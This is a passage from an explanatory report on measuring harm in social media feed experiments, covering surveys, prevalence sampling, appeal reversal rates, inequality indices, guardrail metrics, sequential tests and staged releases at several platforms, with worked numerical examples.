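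Researchers have begun to use simulated users to compare changes to feeds. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts from X. Adding two news posts at random positions raised engagement with news from 0.03 to 0.23 actions per feed. Putting the two posts near the top raised it to 1.62. The effect of adding news was in the same direction as in a study of real people, and similar in size for the amount added. The researchers did not check the effect of position, which was the largest, against real people. The model also processed each feed all at once, while real users scroll and may stop early, so its response to position could differ considerably from theirs.

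Showing simulated users a different feed may also change the kind of person the model simulates. A description such as "a 35-year-old teacher" leaves out most of a person's life, and the model may fill in the gaps differently for each version of a feed. The two groups would then differ in more than the change being tested. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that simulated experiments therefore resemble observational studies, even when researchers assign the versions at random. It tries to correct for this by asking the simulated users about characteristics such as income and religion, then adjusting for their answers.

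Simulation could be most useful for studying how creators adapt, which neither replay nor shadow mode can show. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated platform on which both viewers and creators respond to new policies. Krauth proposes a simpler audit that calculates which content a ranking model would reward if creators competed for exposure. In a trial with film ratings, more complex models gave creators a stronger incentive to make films that appealed to men. A team can use this audit to find a bad incentive before launch, but not to predict how many creators would follow it.

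None of these comparisons tested whether a simulator could predict a slow, harmful effect, such as the fall in activity after Facebook removed its quality terms. Platforms could test this using their own unpublished long-term experiments, whose results are unlikely to be in a language model's training data. Until a simulator passes this test, its predictions are more useful for deciding what to measure in a live test than for deciding whether to launch.

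## Which measurements reveal harm that engagement figures hide?

Clicks and watch time record what people do but not why. Someone who watches a video of a street fight to the end may be entertained, horrified or too tired to scroll on, and the log entry is the same in each case. Behaviour can therefore be a misleading guide to people's interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company asked viewers how well individual videos matched their interests, its existing rules for inferring those interests proved right about only 48.3% of the videos they classed as a match.

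Harmful posts can also draw more engagement than harmless ones. In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Many of the 18 experts at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues had seen engagement rise as quality fell, especially for political and health posts. A team looking for harm therefore needs other measurements, each with its own weakness.

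| Measurement | Typical delay | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality scores | Hours | Building and checking classifiers | Miss context |
| Surveys about one post | Days | Interrupting users | Depend on the wording and on who answers |
| Surveys about the whole service | Weeks | Very large samples | Seldom detect the effect of one change |
| Reports and hides | Hours | Very little | Few people use them, and some abuse them |
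| Prevalence | Days or weeks | Labelling | Sensitive to labelling mistakes |
| Appeal reversals | Days or weeks | Reviewers' time | Miss people who never appeal |

### Quality scores and surveys

A quality score rates a post the same for every viewer, for example by how toxic or informative it is. Software can score every post, so a team can quickly compare the feeds of the treatment and control groups. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms already give such scores substantial weight in ranking. This may be why a roughly chronological feed, tested in 2020, increased the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Another sign of quality is approval from people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

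Classifiers are less reliable when harm depends on context. "I know where you live" may be a joke from a friend and a threat from a stranger. A survey can pick up the difference because the people answering it are the ones who received the messages.

The simplest surveys ask a random sample of users about a post they have just seen. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive". Participants had often found that small differences in wording changed the answers. For example, asking users whether a post angers them can give a different result from asking whether it would anger others. Several also found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".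 A company can also try out questions until the answers support a decision it already favours.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions that Meta put to users in 18 countries. The questions were whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each received between 59,000 and 76,000 answers. Without any survey data, a model correctly predicted in 78% of cases whether someone would return the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

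Asking users how likely they are to return measures expected use, so it predicts use well but is a poor test for harm. Someone who can't stop watching at three in the morning could truthfully answer "very likely". Asking "Was this video worth your time?" predicts return visits less well, but it lets that person report that the video wasn't worth watching.

Surveys can also understate harm when unhappy users reply less often than others. If 20% of users are unhappy and 2% of them answer a survey, compared with 4% of the others, only about 11% of the answers will come from unhappy users. Bakhshi and colleagues gave more weight to types of people who seldom replied, based on characteristics such as age, region and activity. This can't correct the bias if happy and unhappy people of the same type reply at different rates. An A/B test is less vulnerable because the bias may be similar in both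 groups, but its survey still misses people who left because of the change.

Surveys about the whole service are the most direct way to ask about well-being, but they rarely detect the effect of a single change. Even Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Large ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations 80% of the time, a test needs about 6,300 answers per group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000.

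Narrow survey questions can detect effects that broad ones miss. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, although general well-being did not change. In another experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made bullying less severe but no less common. A survey that asked only whether people had been bullied would have missed the improvement.

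Platforms can also train a model to predict survey answers and use its predictions in ranking. In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that this helps retain users, although several platforms said privately that it could. Meta has since published two encouraging tests. The first included more than 10 million users and used a model trained on answers to the question about interests. Low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and rule violations by 0.34%, while engagement rose by 5.2%. In the second, a 14-day test, Bakhshi and colleagues used the question about returning. Reported content fell by 1.36%, and sessions per user rose by 0.03%, though the margin of error on that rise was almost as large.

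The better ratings in the first test are weak evidence of less harm, because Meta had trained the model to improve those ratings. The drops in violations and reports are stronger evidence, because the model wasn't trained to reduce either. Neither test shows that the benefits last.

### Reports and hides

Platforms can count reports, blocks and clicks on "not interested" as soon as people make them, at almost no cost. *Long Term User Value* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) treats users' controls and settings as the most robust guide to what they value, where such data exist. These signals can help even when they are rare. An internal Facebook analysis in 2022 found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike, the prevalence of viral inflammatory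 content fell by 8–10%.

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users used any control other than "follow". Usage depends heavily on design. When Instagram users had to choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by prompting people or making its controls easier to find. A team that moves the report button while changing the ranking could therefore see reports double even if harm has stayed the same.

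Some people report posts they merely disagree with, hoping to get them demoted. Platforms limit this by capping the influence of reports or giving less weight to users whose past reports proved unreliable. A fall in reports doesn't necessarily mean less harm, since people may stop reporting if they think nobody reads their reports.

### Prevalence from labelled samples

Prevalence doesn't depend on anyone complaining. A team draws a random sample of views, and reviewers decide whether each one showed a violation. The estimate and its margin of error are

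prevalence = violating views in sample / n

margin ≈ 2 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where n is the number of views in the sample and p is the estimated prevalence. If reviewers find 50 violations in 50,000 views, the estimate is 0.10% with a margin of about 0.03 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 0.07% and 0.13%. At 30 seconds per view, the labelling takes about 420 hours.

That sample is far too small to detect a rise from 0.10% to 0.11%, even though that would mean 10% more views of violating content. Reducing the margin of error on the difference between two versions to 0.01 percentage points would take around 800,000 labels for each version, or 13,000 hours of work in total.

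*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to reduce this cost. A model samples popular and risky content more heavily, and the estimate corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of views as risky, and these contain 80% of the violations in the example above. The team labels 8,000 risky views and 42,000 others, then weights each group by its true share of all views. With the same 50,000 labels, the margin falls from 0.028 points to 0.015. The published system also uses a language model for the labelling, which its developers check against examples with known answers, and this makes daily estimates practical.

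Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that the company can estimate only an upper limit on the prevalence of very rare violations. If reviewers find no violations in 50,000 views, the true prevalence could still be as high as 0.006%. On a platform with a billion views a day, that would be 60,000 violating views.

Labelling mistakes can distort a prevalence estimate more than sampling error does. If the true prevalence is 0.10% and reviewers catch 90% of violations but wrongly label 0.1% of permitted views, they will report about 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not this bias. Meta may have two people label the same item and a third settle disagreements. In an A/B test, reviewers should not know which version produced a view, so that their expectations can't influence the comparison.

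Prevalence also changes when a platform changes its rules. YouTube's version is the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. YouTube (2021) put the rate at 0.16–0.18%, over 70% lower than in 2017. In early 2025 the company tightened its rules on gambling content, and the reported rate rose slightly as a result, though viewers were not necessarily seeing anything worse.

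It is also hard to judge scale from a percentage alone. The NZ Herald reported that YouTube would not disclose how many views its violating videos had received. At five billion views a day, a rate of 0.17% would mean 8.5 million daily views of violating videos.

### What appeals miss

Prevalence measures violations that stay up, so a team also needs to know how many permitted posts the platform takes down. The reversal rate is the share of appealed removals that the platform reverses. It takes little extra work to calculate, because the platform already has to decide the appeals, and it can reveal a new fault within days.

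The share of appeals that succeed is an unreliable guide to the share of all removals that are mistaken. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 of the removals in each language are mistakes. Users appeal 2% of the correct removals in both languages. They appeal 10% of the mistaken removals in the first language but only 2% in the second, where the appeal form is badly translated. If reviewers decide every case correctly, they overturn 100 of 280 appeals (36%) in the first language and 20 of 200 (10%) in the second, even though the error rate is 10% in both.

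| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 10% | 10% |
| Appeals | 280 | 200 |
| Removals reversed | 100 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | 36% | 10% |

A team using reversal rates would focus on the first language, although users of the second are treated just as badly and get much less redress. The rate also falls if reviewers start rejecting appeals too readily, which makes moderation look more accurate when it has got worse.

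Meta estimates precision by re-examining a random sample of removals, so the estimate doesn't depend on which users appeal. A sample of 1,000 removals from each language would put the error rate at about 10% in both, with a margin of about two percentage points. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes how the company uses precision and the number of removals to estimate how many mistakes it makes. At 90% precision, 100 million removals would include 10 million mistakes.

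### Harm hidden in an average

A team can measure harm accurately and still miss it by looking only at the average. Suppose a ranking change leads 98% of users to see 0.5% less harmful content and the other 2% to see 20% more. If everyone started with the same exposure, the average change is

0.98 × (−0.5%) + 0.02 × 20% = −0.09%

The team would record a small improvement in average exposure to harmful content, even though 2% of users would be seeing a fifth more of it. On a platform with 10 million users, that is 200,000 people. If they had started with five times as much exposure as everyone else, the average would instead have risen by 1.4%.

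Participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how often effects differ between groups of users. Several platforms often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users, but other participants thought that most ranking changes affected most groups in similar proportions. Even a proportional effect can expose some people to many more additional harmful posts than others. A 10% rise means one more harmful post a month for someone who usually sees ten, and 20 more for someone who usually sees 200.

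Measuring the most exposed users separately can reveal harm that engagement figures hide. Researchers have described a change to YouTube's recommender system that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it. In an A/B test, the team should choose these users from data collected before the test begins, because the change may affect who sees the most of this content.

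Searching many groups for harm produces false alarms, just as watching many measures does. A team that divides users into 20 countries, five age bands and two levels of activity has 200 groups to compare. At the usual 5% significance threshold, it should expect about ten false alarms from a harmless change. The team could demand much stronger evidence by dividing that threshold by 200, but each group would then need about 2.6 times as many users to detect the same effect equally often. It is usually better to name a few groups of concern in advance and retest any other finding on different users. About 95% of the false alarms would disappear in the second test, while a large real effect would probably show up again.

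Some of the people most at risk don't belong to any group the platform can identify. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, but a platform seldom knows who has one.

### Measuring inequality

An inequality measure can show that a change has affected people unevenly without requiring the team to guess who they are. LinkedIn adopted the Atkinson index, which economists use to study incomes:

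A = 1 − [(1/n) × Σ xᵢ^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε)) / average x

Here xᵢ is the amount that person i has, such as sessions per week, and n is the number of people. The team chooses ε to reflect how much it dislikes inequality. ε must be positive and, in this formula, can't equal 1. The index is 0 if everyone has the same amount, and higher values mean more inequality.

If two users each have ten sessions a week, the Atkinson index of inequality is 0. If one has four and the other 16, the average is still ten, but the index is 0.1 when ε, which sets how much inequality counts, is 0.5. A manager with this ε would consider nine sessions each just as good as the unequal split. LinkedIn proposed choosing ε by asking decision-makers how many sessions they would give up for a more equal distribution.

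*Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how LinkedIn compared an inequality index between treatment and control groups in thousands of tests over more than a year. Changes with no average effect often still affected inequality. One feature's promotion did no average harm to the rest of the site but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn cancelled it. Alerts about new jobs reduced inequality, helping poorly connected members most. Reviewers who contacted the teams responsible for the most unequal results often learned that the effect was unintended.

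At Twitter, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) compared several inequality measures in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, using data on more than 100 million authors. The top 1% of authors received over 70% of every type of engagement studied. Views were more unequal when Twitter recommended posts from accounts that readers didn't follow, particularly among authors with few followers. The researchers preferred the share going to the top few per cent of authors over the Atkinson index, partly because the share is easier to explain.

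Neither measure shows which groups lose. If the users with four and 16 sessions swap places, the index stays the same, so it might not detect a change that moves an audience from one ethnic group to another. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) recommends inequality measures as a possible stand-in for average differences between groups when a platform can't measure those directly. Lazovich and colleagues warn that inequality measures can never fully replace comparisons between groups.

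Inequality measures also suit harm poorly, because the index improves if people who were spared begin to suffer as much as everyone else. They can miss concentrated harm too. In the example where 2% of users see 20% more harmful content, the Atkinson index with ε at 0.5 rises from 0 to only about 0.0002. A change that small would be very hard to detect on a real platform, where exposure already varies widely. Comparing the most exposed users directly could reveal the harm if they were the ones affected.

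## How does a staged release decide whether to expand, stop or roll back?

Before a staged release begins, the team should decide which results would make it expand, stop or roll back the change. It chooses guardrail metrics and sets how much harm it will tolerate on each. It then gives the new version to a small share of users, checks that the treatment and control groups are the expected sizes, and tests for harm. If the data show too much harm, the team rolls the change back. If the data rule out that much harm, it expands the release and tests again. Often the data are inconclusive, and companies differ in how they handle that case.

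### Choosing guardrails and margins

Some guardrail metrics, such as app crashes and overall use, apply to every change, while others protect the feature under test. Spotify requires both kinds, according to *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026). InfoQ (2021) reported that Airbnb introduced shared guardrails because a change that helps one team's metrics can hurt another's.

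The tolerated worsening, or margin, can't be zero, because no test can show that an effect is exactly zero. The margin is easier to judge as a number of people. On the invented platform from earlier, with 10 million users of whom 2.0% leave each week, a margin of 0.08 percentage points would permit 8,000 extra departures a week. Ten launches that each used the whole margin would all pass, but together they would raise weekly departures from 2.0% to 2.8%. Rydberg advises setting guardrails before the test, since a team that has already seen the results will explain away each regression.

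### Checking the group sizes

If the platform assigns users evenly, the two groups should be almost the same size. A larger gap than chance would produce is called a sample ratio mismatch, and it usually means that the comparison is broken. For an even split, the test is

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of users in the two groups. Suppose the logs of a 1% release show 100,000 people in the control group and 98,500 in the treatment group. Then z is about 3.4, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand tests.

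A gap of 1.5% matters because the missing people may be the ones the change hurt most. If the new version crashes on old phones before it can record a visit, their owners are missing from the treatment group's data. The gap is 15 times as large as the 0.1-point rise in departures that the platform's engineers were trying to detect. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* classes experiments with a mismatch as invalid, whatever their other results, so the team has to find the fault and start again. A test can be faulty even when the groups are equal, because a fault can affect both, as the missing search box at Microsoft News did.

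### Failing to find harm and ruling it out

A team can test whether the data show that a guardrail got worse (an inferiority test) or whether the data rule out a worsening larger than the margin (a non-inferiority test). The table applies both tests to some possible results on the invented platform, with a margin of 0.08 points.

| Users per group | Estimated rise in departures (points) | 95% confidence interval | Harm detected? | Rise above margin ruled out? |
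|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 | No | No |
| 1 million | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 | No | Yes |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | Yes | No |
| 5 million | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests produce the same estimate, but only the larger one shows that the change is acceptable, because the smaller one is compatible with a rise of 0.15 points, nearly twice the margin. In the last row, departures did rise, but by less than the team had agreed to tolerate.

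A company that checks only whether harm is statistically significant rewards small tests, because tests with fewer users are less likely to detect harm. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes to remove this incentive with guardrails based on expected loss, the average harm across the effects that are plausible given the data. Suppose two tests both estimate no change in the share of users who leave, one with 100,000 users per group and the other with a million. If improvements count as zero, the expected loss is about 0.025 percentage points in the small test and 0.008 in the large one. Only the large test would pass a limit of 0.01.

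Inferiority tests are still useful for catching obvious faults. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* recommends that inexperienced teams start with them, because they don't require a margin and beginners tend to set margins too tight or too loose.

### How many users a test needs

For an event that happens to a share p of users, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the difference the team wants to detect. The 16 is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which follows from the general formula in Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

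Suppose 1% of users report harassment each month, and the team wants to detect a 5% relative rise, from 1% to 1.05%. Then d is 0.0005 and

n = 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² ≈ 634,000

Now suppose 0.01% of users lose their accounts by mistake each month. To detect the same relative rise, d is 0.000005 and

n = 16 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 / 0.000005² ≈ 64 million

Detecting an effect on an event that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as many users. A 1% release reaches 634,000 people on a platform with 63 million users. To reach 64 million people, the platform would need 6.4 billion users, about three-quarters of the world's population.

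The next table shows the smallest relative rise that the invented platform, with its 10 million users, could reliably detect at each stage.

| Share of users on the new version | Harassment reports (1% of users) | Mistaken suspensions (0.01% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | More than double |
| 10% | 4% | 40% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |

No stage of this release could reliably detect a 5% rise in mistaken suspensions, which on this platform would mean about 50 more people wrongly losing their accounts each month. On a platform with a billion users, the same rise would affect 5,000 more people a month, and a 1% release could reliably detect only rises of about 13% or more. A successful 1% release is therefore good evidence that there is no serious fault, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a rare harm has increased modestly.

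A staged release often tests a change on fewer people than its percentage suggests, because many changes affect only some users. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) reported in *SQR* that 60% of experiments at LinkedIn affected fewer than 10% of active users. If a change to a settings page affects a tenth of users, a 1% release on the invented platform tests it on only 10,000 people.

Rydberg notes that adjusting for users' earlier behaviour can halve the sample a test needs. The adjustment helps most when earlier behaviour predicts the outcome well, as it does for listening time, and probably helps little with mistaken suspensions. For those, a team can instead track more common events that tend to come first, such as warnings or temporary restrictions, or have reviewers check a sample of suspensions.

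### Looking more than once

A team that checks for harm every day has more chances to mistake random variation for harm. At the usual significance level, each check of a harmless change has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team acts on the first alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 tests with no real effect and checked each one five times. In 16.5% of the tests, at least one check gave a false alarm. The rate would be about 23% if the five checks were independent, but later checks reuse earlier data, so their errors overlap.

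Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. In a group sequential test, the team plans a fixed number of looks and divides the permitted 5% false positive rate among them. For five evenly spaced looks, the Pocock design requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors every time, instead of the usual 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming design requires 4.56 at the first look, and its threshold falls gradually to 2.04 at the last. This makes it more sensitive than the Pocock design at the end, but only a very large effect would stop the test at the first look. For a guardrail against sudden faults, the Pocock design's lower early threshold may be worth the loss of sensitivity later.

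An always-valid test lets the team check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. In the *Bayes with No Shame* simulation, one gave false alarms only 3.1% of the time. But always-valid tests miss more real effects. Schultzberg cites a Spotify comparison in which they detected a typical effect 72–76% of the time, compared with about 90% for group sequential tests. Spotify uses group sequential tests almost exclusively.

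*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) tested a group sequential method on about 2,000 of Meta's experiments. Each day from the fifth, the method calculated the probability that the change would pass the company's usual test at the end. If the probability was high enough, the change was launched, and if it was low enough, the change was abandoned. This would have shortened the average test by 43%, from 14 days to about eight. Error rates were consistent with the targets of at most 10% false positives and at least 80% power.

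These guarantees hold only if teams follow the signal. If a team keeps collecting data after a signal to abandon a change, the change has more chances to cross the launch threshold by luck. Perini and colleagues therefore recommend that software carry out the decision, unless a data-quality check set in advance has failed.

But they also report that people wait partly to let guardrail metrics stabilize, which is sensible. The method was designed to judge a single measure quickly, and ending a test 43% sooner can widen the margin of error on every guardrail by up to a third. It also leaves less time for slow effects to appear. A team can avoid much of this problem by stopping early for harm but requiring a minimum duration before launch.

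### Many guardrails at once

A team that stops a release whenever any guardrail metric looks worse will get more false alarms as it adds metrics. If it tests eight independent metrics at a 5% significance threshold, a harmless change has a 34% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by eight (the Bonferroni correction) keeps that chance just under 5%.

If the team instead launches only when every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test, extra guardrails block good changes. Suppose a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each one. With ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing them all is

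0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove that the team doesn't need a stricter standard for each guardrail when a change must pass all of them. A change that truly breaches one guardrail has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and requiring it to pass other tests can't raise its overall chance above that. The team does need more users. To give a good change an 80% chance of passing ten guardrails and a success metric, each test needs about a 98% chance of passing it, which takes a little over twice as many users as an 80% chance per test.

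This is often impractical for companies that monitor 100 or more metrics. LinkedIn instead limited the expected share of alarms that were false. In the early stages of a release, it expanded the release if no metric showed excessive risk after this correction and at least 80% showed tolerable risk. The rest could remain undecided. That rule is reasonable for 100 measures of general use, but a measure of rare harm tends to stay undecided, so a team should not let good results on easier metrics make up for it.

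### Release systems at four companies

Airbnb's Safe Deploys system automatically stops experiments that cause severe harm. In the first 24 hours of an experiment, it gradually raises the share of users on the new version and shuts the experiment down if a metric falls by more than 20% with strong statistical evidence (an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less). Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues report in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* that teams used it for over 85% of experiment starts and that it helped prevent dozens of incidents. Nearly a quarter of Airbnb's teams had previously expanded releases by hand, and they often missed significant harm because it wasn't obvious on a chart. A 20% threshold suits automatic shutdown because few people would argue for keeping a change that harmful, but smaller harms have to be caught in the fuller analysis that follows.

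Uber's Auto Rollouts system monitors crashes, frozen screens and steps such as requesting a trip. It uses an always-valid test to check whether the difference between the groups exceeds a threshold, and automatically reverses the release if it does. Otherwise, it keeps monitoring until enough people have used the new version that the test would likely have detected such a difference. For one common metric, Uber says about 18,000 users are enough to rule out a 3% change with 90% confidence. Rare harms require far larger samples, which is why automatic systems concentrate on crashes and frequent actions.

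LinkedIn's system, as Xu and colleagues described it in 2018, also takes account of how many people a change could hurt. It calculates

risk = |relative change in the metric| × share of users affected × share on the new version

and expands only as far as the risk stays within a tolerance set for each metric. Suppose a change lowers a metric by 4% among the half of users it affects, and the tolerance is 0.5%. At 25% of traffic the risk is 4% × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5%, which is just acceptable. At 50% it would be 1%, so the release stops at 25%. The real formula sets minimum values for both shares, so that a terrible effect on a small group still counts as too risky. It also treats rises as risky, because apparent improvements sometimes turn out to be bad.

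The stages were 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of traffic. If the evidence was still inconclusive after seven days, the system recommended expanding. For a single metric, LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back an acceptable one. Xu and colleagues explain that the company accepted the higher risk because it had systems for identifying bad experiments quickly. They also warn that a long, small release can do more damage than a short, large one. If a change cuts revenue by 1%, two weeks at 10% of traffic costs as much as 1.4 days at full launch and is still too small a test to detect the loss. Two days at 50% costs as much as one day at full launch and does detect it. This argument is convincing for revenue but weaker for harms such as harassment, because the company can't make up for these later and even a 50% release may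 fail to detect them.

In a replay of 484 past experiments, the system would have stopped 29% before the 50% stage, and the others would have reached that stage in roughly half the time. Some of the stopped experiments may have been beneficial, since the system also flags large improvements, and nobody checked whether stopping them would have been the right decision.

Spotify's rule for the final decision is to recommend launching a change only if at least one success metric improves, every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test, no metric gets significantly worse and no quality check fails. The third condition would block the change in the last row of the earlier table, even though the harm is within the margin. Schultzberg applied a simplified rule, without the last two conditions, to 1,296 recent experiments that included 1,840 comparisons between a new version and a control. Under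 that rule, 23.1% of the comparisons would have led to a launch.

Automated launch decisions also depend on complete records. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an automated path from research to launch review for recommender systems, and found that guardrails could block candidates that had passed on the main score. Guardrail records survived for only some of the experiments, and the paper does not count a missing record as a pass. A release system shouldn't either, because a logging failure would then look like a change with no side effects.

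### How many experiments do guardrails stop?

Rydberg writes that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions, but the company defines this figure inconsistently, so it isn't reliable evidence of how often well-meant changes do harm. Later in the same post, the 42% are changes that "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else". Spotify's page on guardrail metrics also counts experiments in which the success metric showed no improvement. *The Real ROI of Experimentation* (Rydberg, 2026) describes the 42% as experiments that teams decided not to ship after guardrails detected problems.

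Spotify's research papers don't settle the question. The 2024 paper supports the decision rule with proofs and simulations, not a count of past experiments. Schultzberg's 2026 analysis implies that about 77% of comparisons would not launch, but that figure includes changes that simply failed to show a benefit or lacked enough data to pass a guardrail.

*Beyond Winning* is the most useful check. It reports that in the parts of Spotify that run about 80% of its experiments, about 12% of experiments succeed and 64% produce a clear result. The 52% that produce a clear result without succeeding find either a regression or a reliable absence of any effect. So 42% could have found regressions, which would leave 10% with no effect. The broader definition fits less well, because changes that failed to improve their target should make up most of the 88% that didn't succeed.

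The narrow definition is therefore arithmetically plausible but unconfirmed. The figure also comes from posts promoting a testing product that Spotify sells. Guardrails probably do stop many changes at Spotify, but the figure doesn't show that 42% of changes would have harmed users. Even a real regression may be a slightly slower app or a shift from podcasts to music.

### When measures conflict

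A team can use statistics to determine that one measure improved and another got worse, but not to decide which matters more. Facebook faced this choice in 2020, according to the New York Times report *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). The company had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts people would consider bad, then ranked those posts lower.

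The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

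Sessions therefore acted as a guardrail metric that tolerated almost no decline. The summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying a weaker version. A Facebook spokesman told the Times that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, which may still be true.

The Times gave no figures for either effect, so we can't tell how much Facebook gave up. Suppose the strong version had cut views of "bad" posts by 30% and sessions by 0.5%, while the weak one had cut those views by 10% and left sessions unchanged. Choosing the weak version would mean valuing 0.5% of sessions above a further 20-percentage-point cut in those views. Some managers might defend that choice, but they should have to make it openly.

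The fall in sessions was also ambiguous. People may have found the calmer feed dull, or they may have stopped returning to arguments they regretted joining. Sessions might have recovered, as time spent did after Facebook limited its notifications. A longer test that included surveys could have helped distinguish these possibilities before the company weakened the change.

*Neutral Is Not Free* suggests that a central board set explicit weights for trading one measure against another. This would stop each team from choosing weights that favour its own launch. The board's weights could still be wrong, for example if a board responsible for growth gave too much weight to lost sessions.

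## Why can a test on a small share of users misjudge the full launch?

During an A/B test on 1% of users, almost everyone still has the old version, so creators and models have barely begun to adapt to the new one. The test accurately predicts the effect of the launch only if each user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users get. This condition is the central part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, and a violation of it is called interference. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces only random error.

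### Shared creators, content and data

Treatment and control users usually share the same creators, so if the new ranking leads creators to write angrier posts, control users see them too. When the new version promotes a post, the likes it collects may also lead the old version to show it to control users. And if the platform trains its models on everyone's behaviour, each version learns from what people did under the other. Luo and colleagues considered this kind of spillover in the sleep-reminder experiment.

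Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as

bias(r) = effect measured with a share r of users on the new version − effect of full launch

The effect of a full launch is the difference between a platform where everyone has the new version and one where everyone has the old version, after users, creators and models have adjusted to each.

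Suppose provocative posts make up 20% of what creators publish under the old ranking, and creators publish more of them as the new ranking spreads:

provocative share of supply = 20% + 10 points × r

The old ranking shows these posts in proportion to their share of supply, and the new one shows them 1.5 times as often. Once creators have adjusted, users see the following.

| Users on the new ranking | Provocative share of supply | Provocative share of control users' views | Provocative share of treated users' views | Measured gap |
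|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | | |
| 1% | 20.1% | 20.1% | 30.15% | 10.05 points |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| 100% | 30% | | 45% | |

Full launch raises the provocative share of views by 25 points, from 20% to 45%. On average, the 1% test measures a rise of 10.05 points, which is 14.95 points too low, and the 50% test measures 12.5 points, half the true effect. If the team had agreed to tolerate a rise of up to 15 points, the change would pass at both stages, no matter how many users took part.

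A test on 1% of users misses nearly all the extra provocative posts that creators would make after a full launch. At 50%, creators have changed what they post, but control users also see more provocative posts than before, so subtracting their share hides part of the increase. Even with 99% of users on the new ranking, the gap between the two groups would be only 14.95 points.

The example assumes that creators respond to ranking, as Clementson argues, and that the test lasts long enough for them to do so. A two-week test might end before creators had changed anything, and it would then show a gap of about 10 points at any stage of the rollout.

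### The evidence from Roblox

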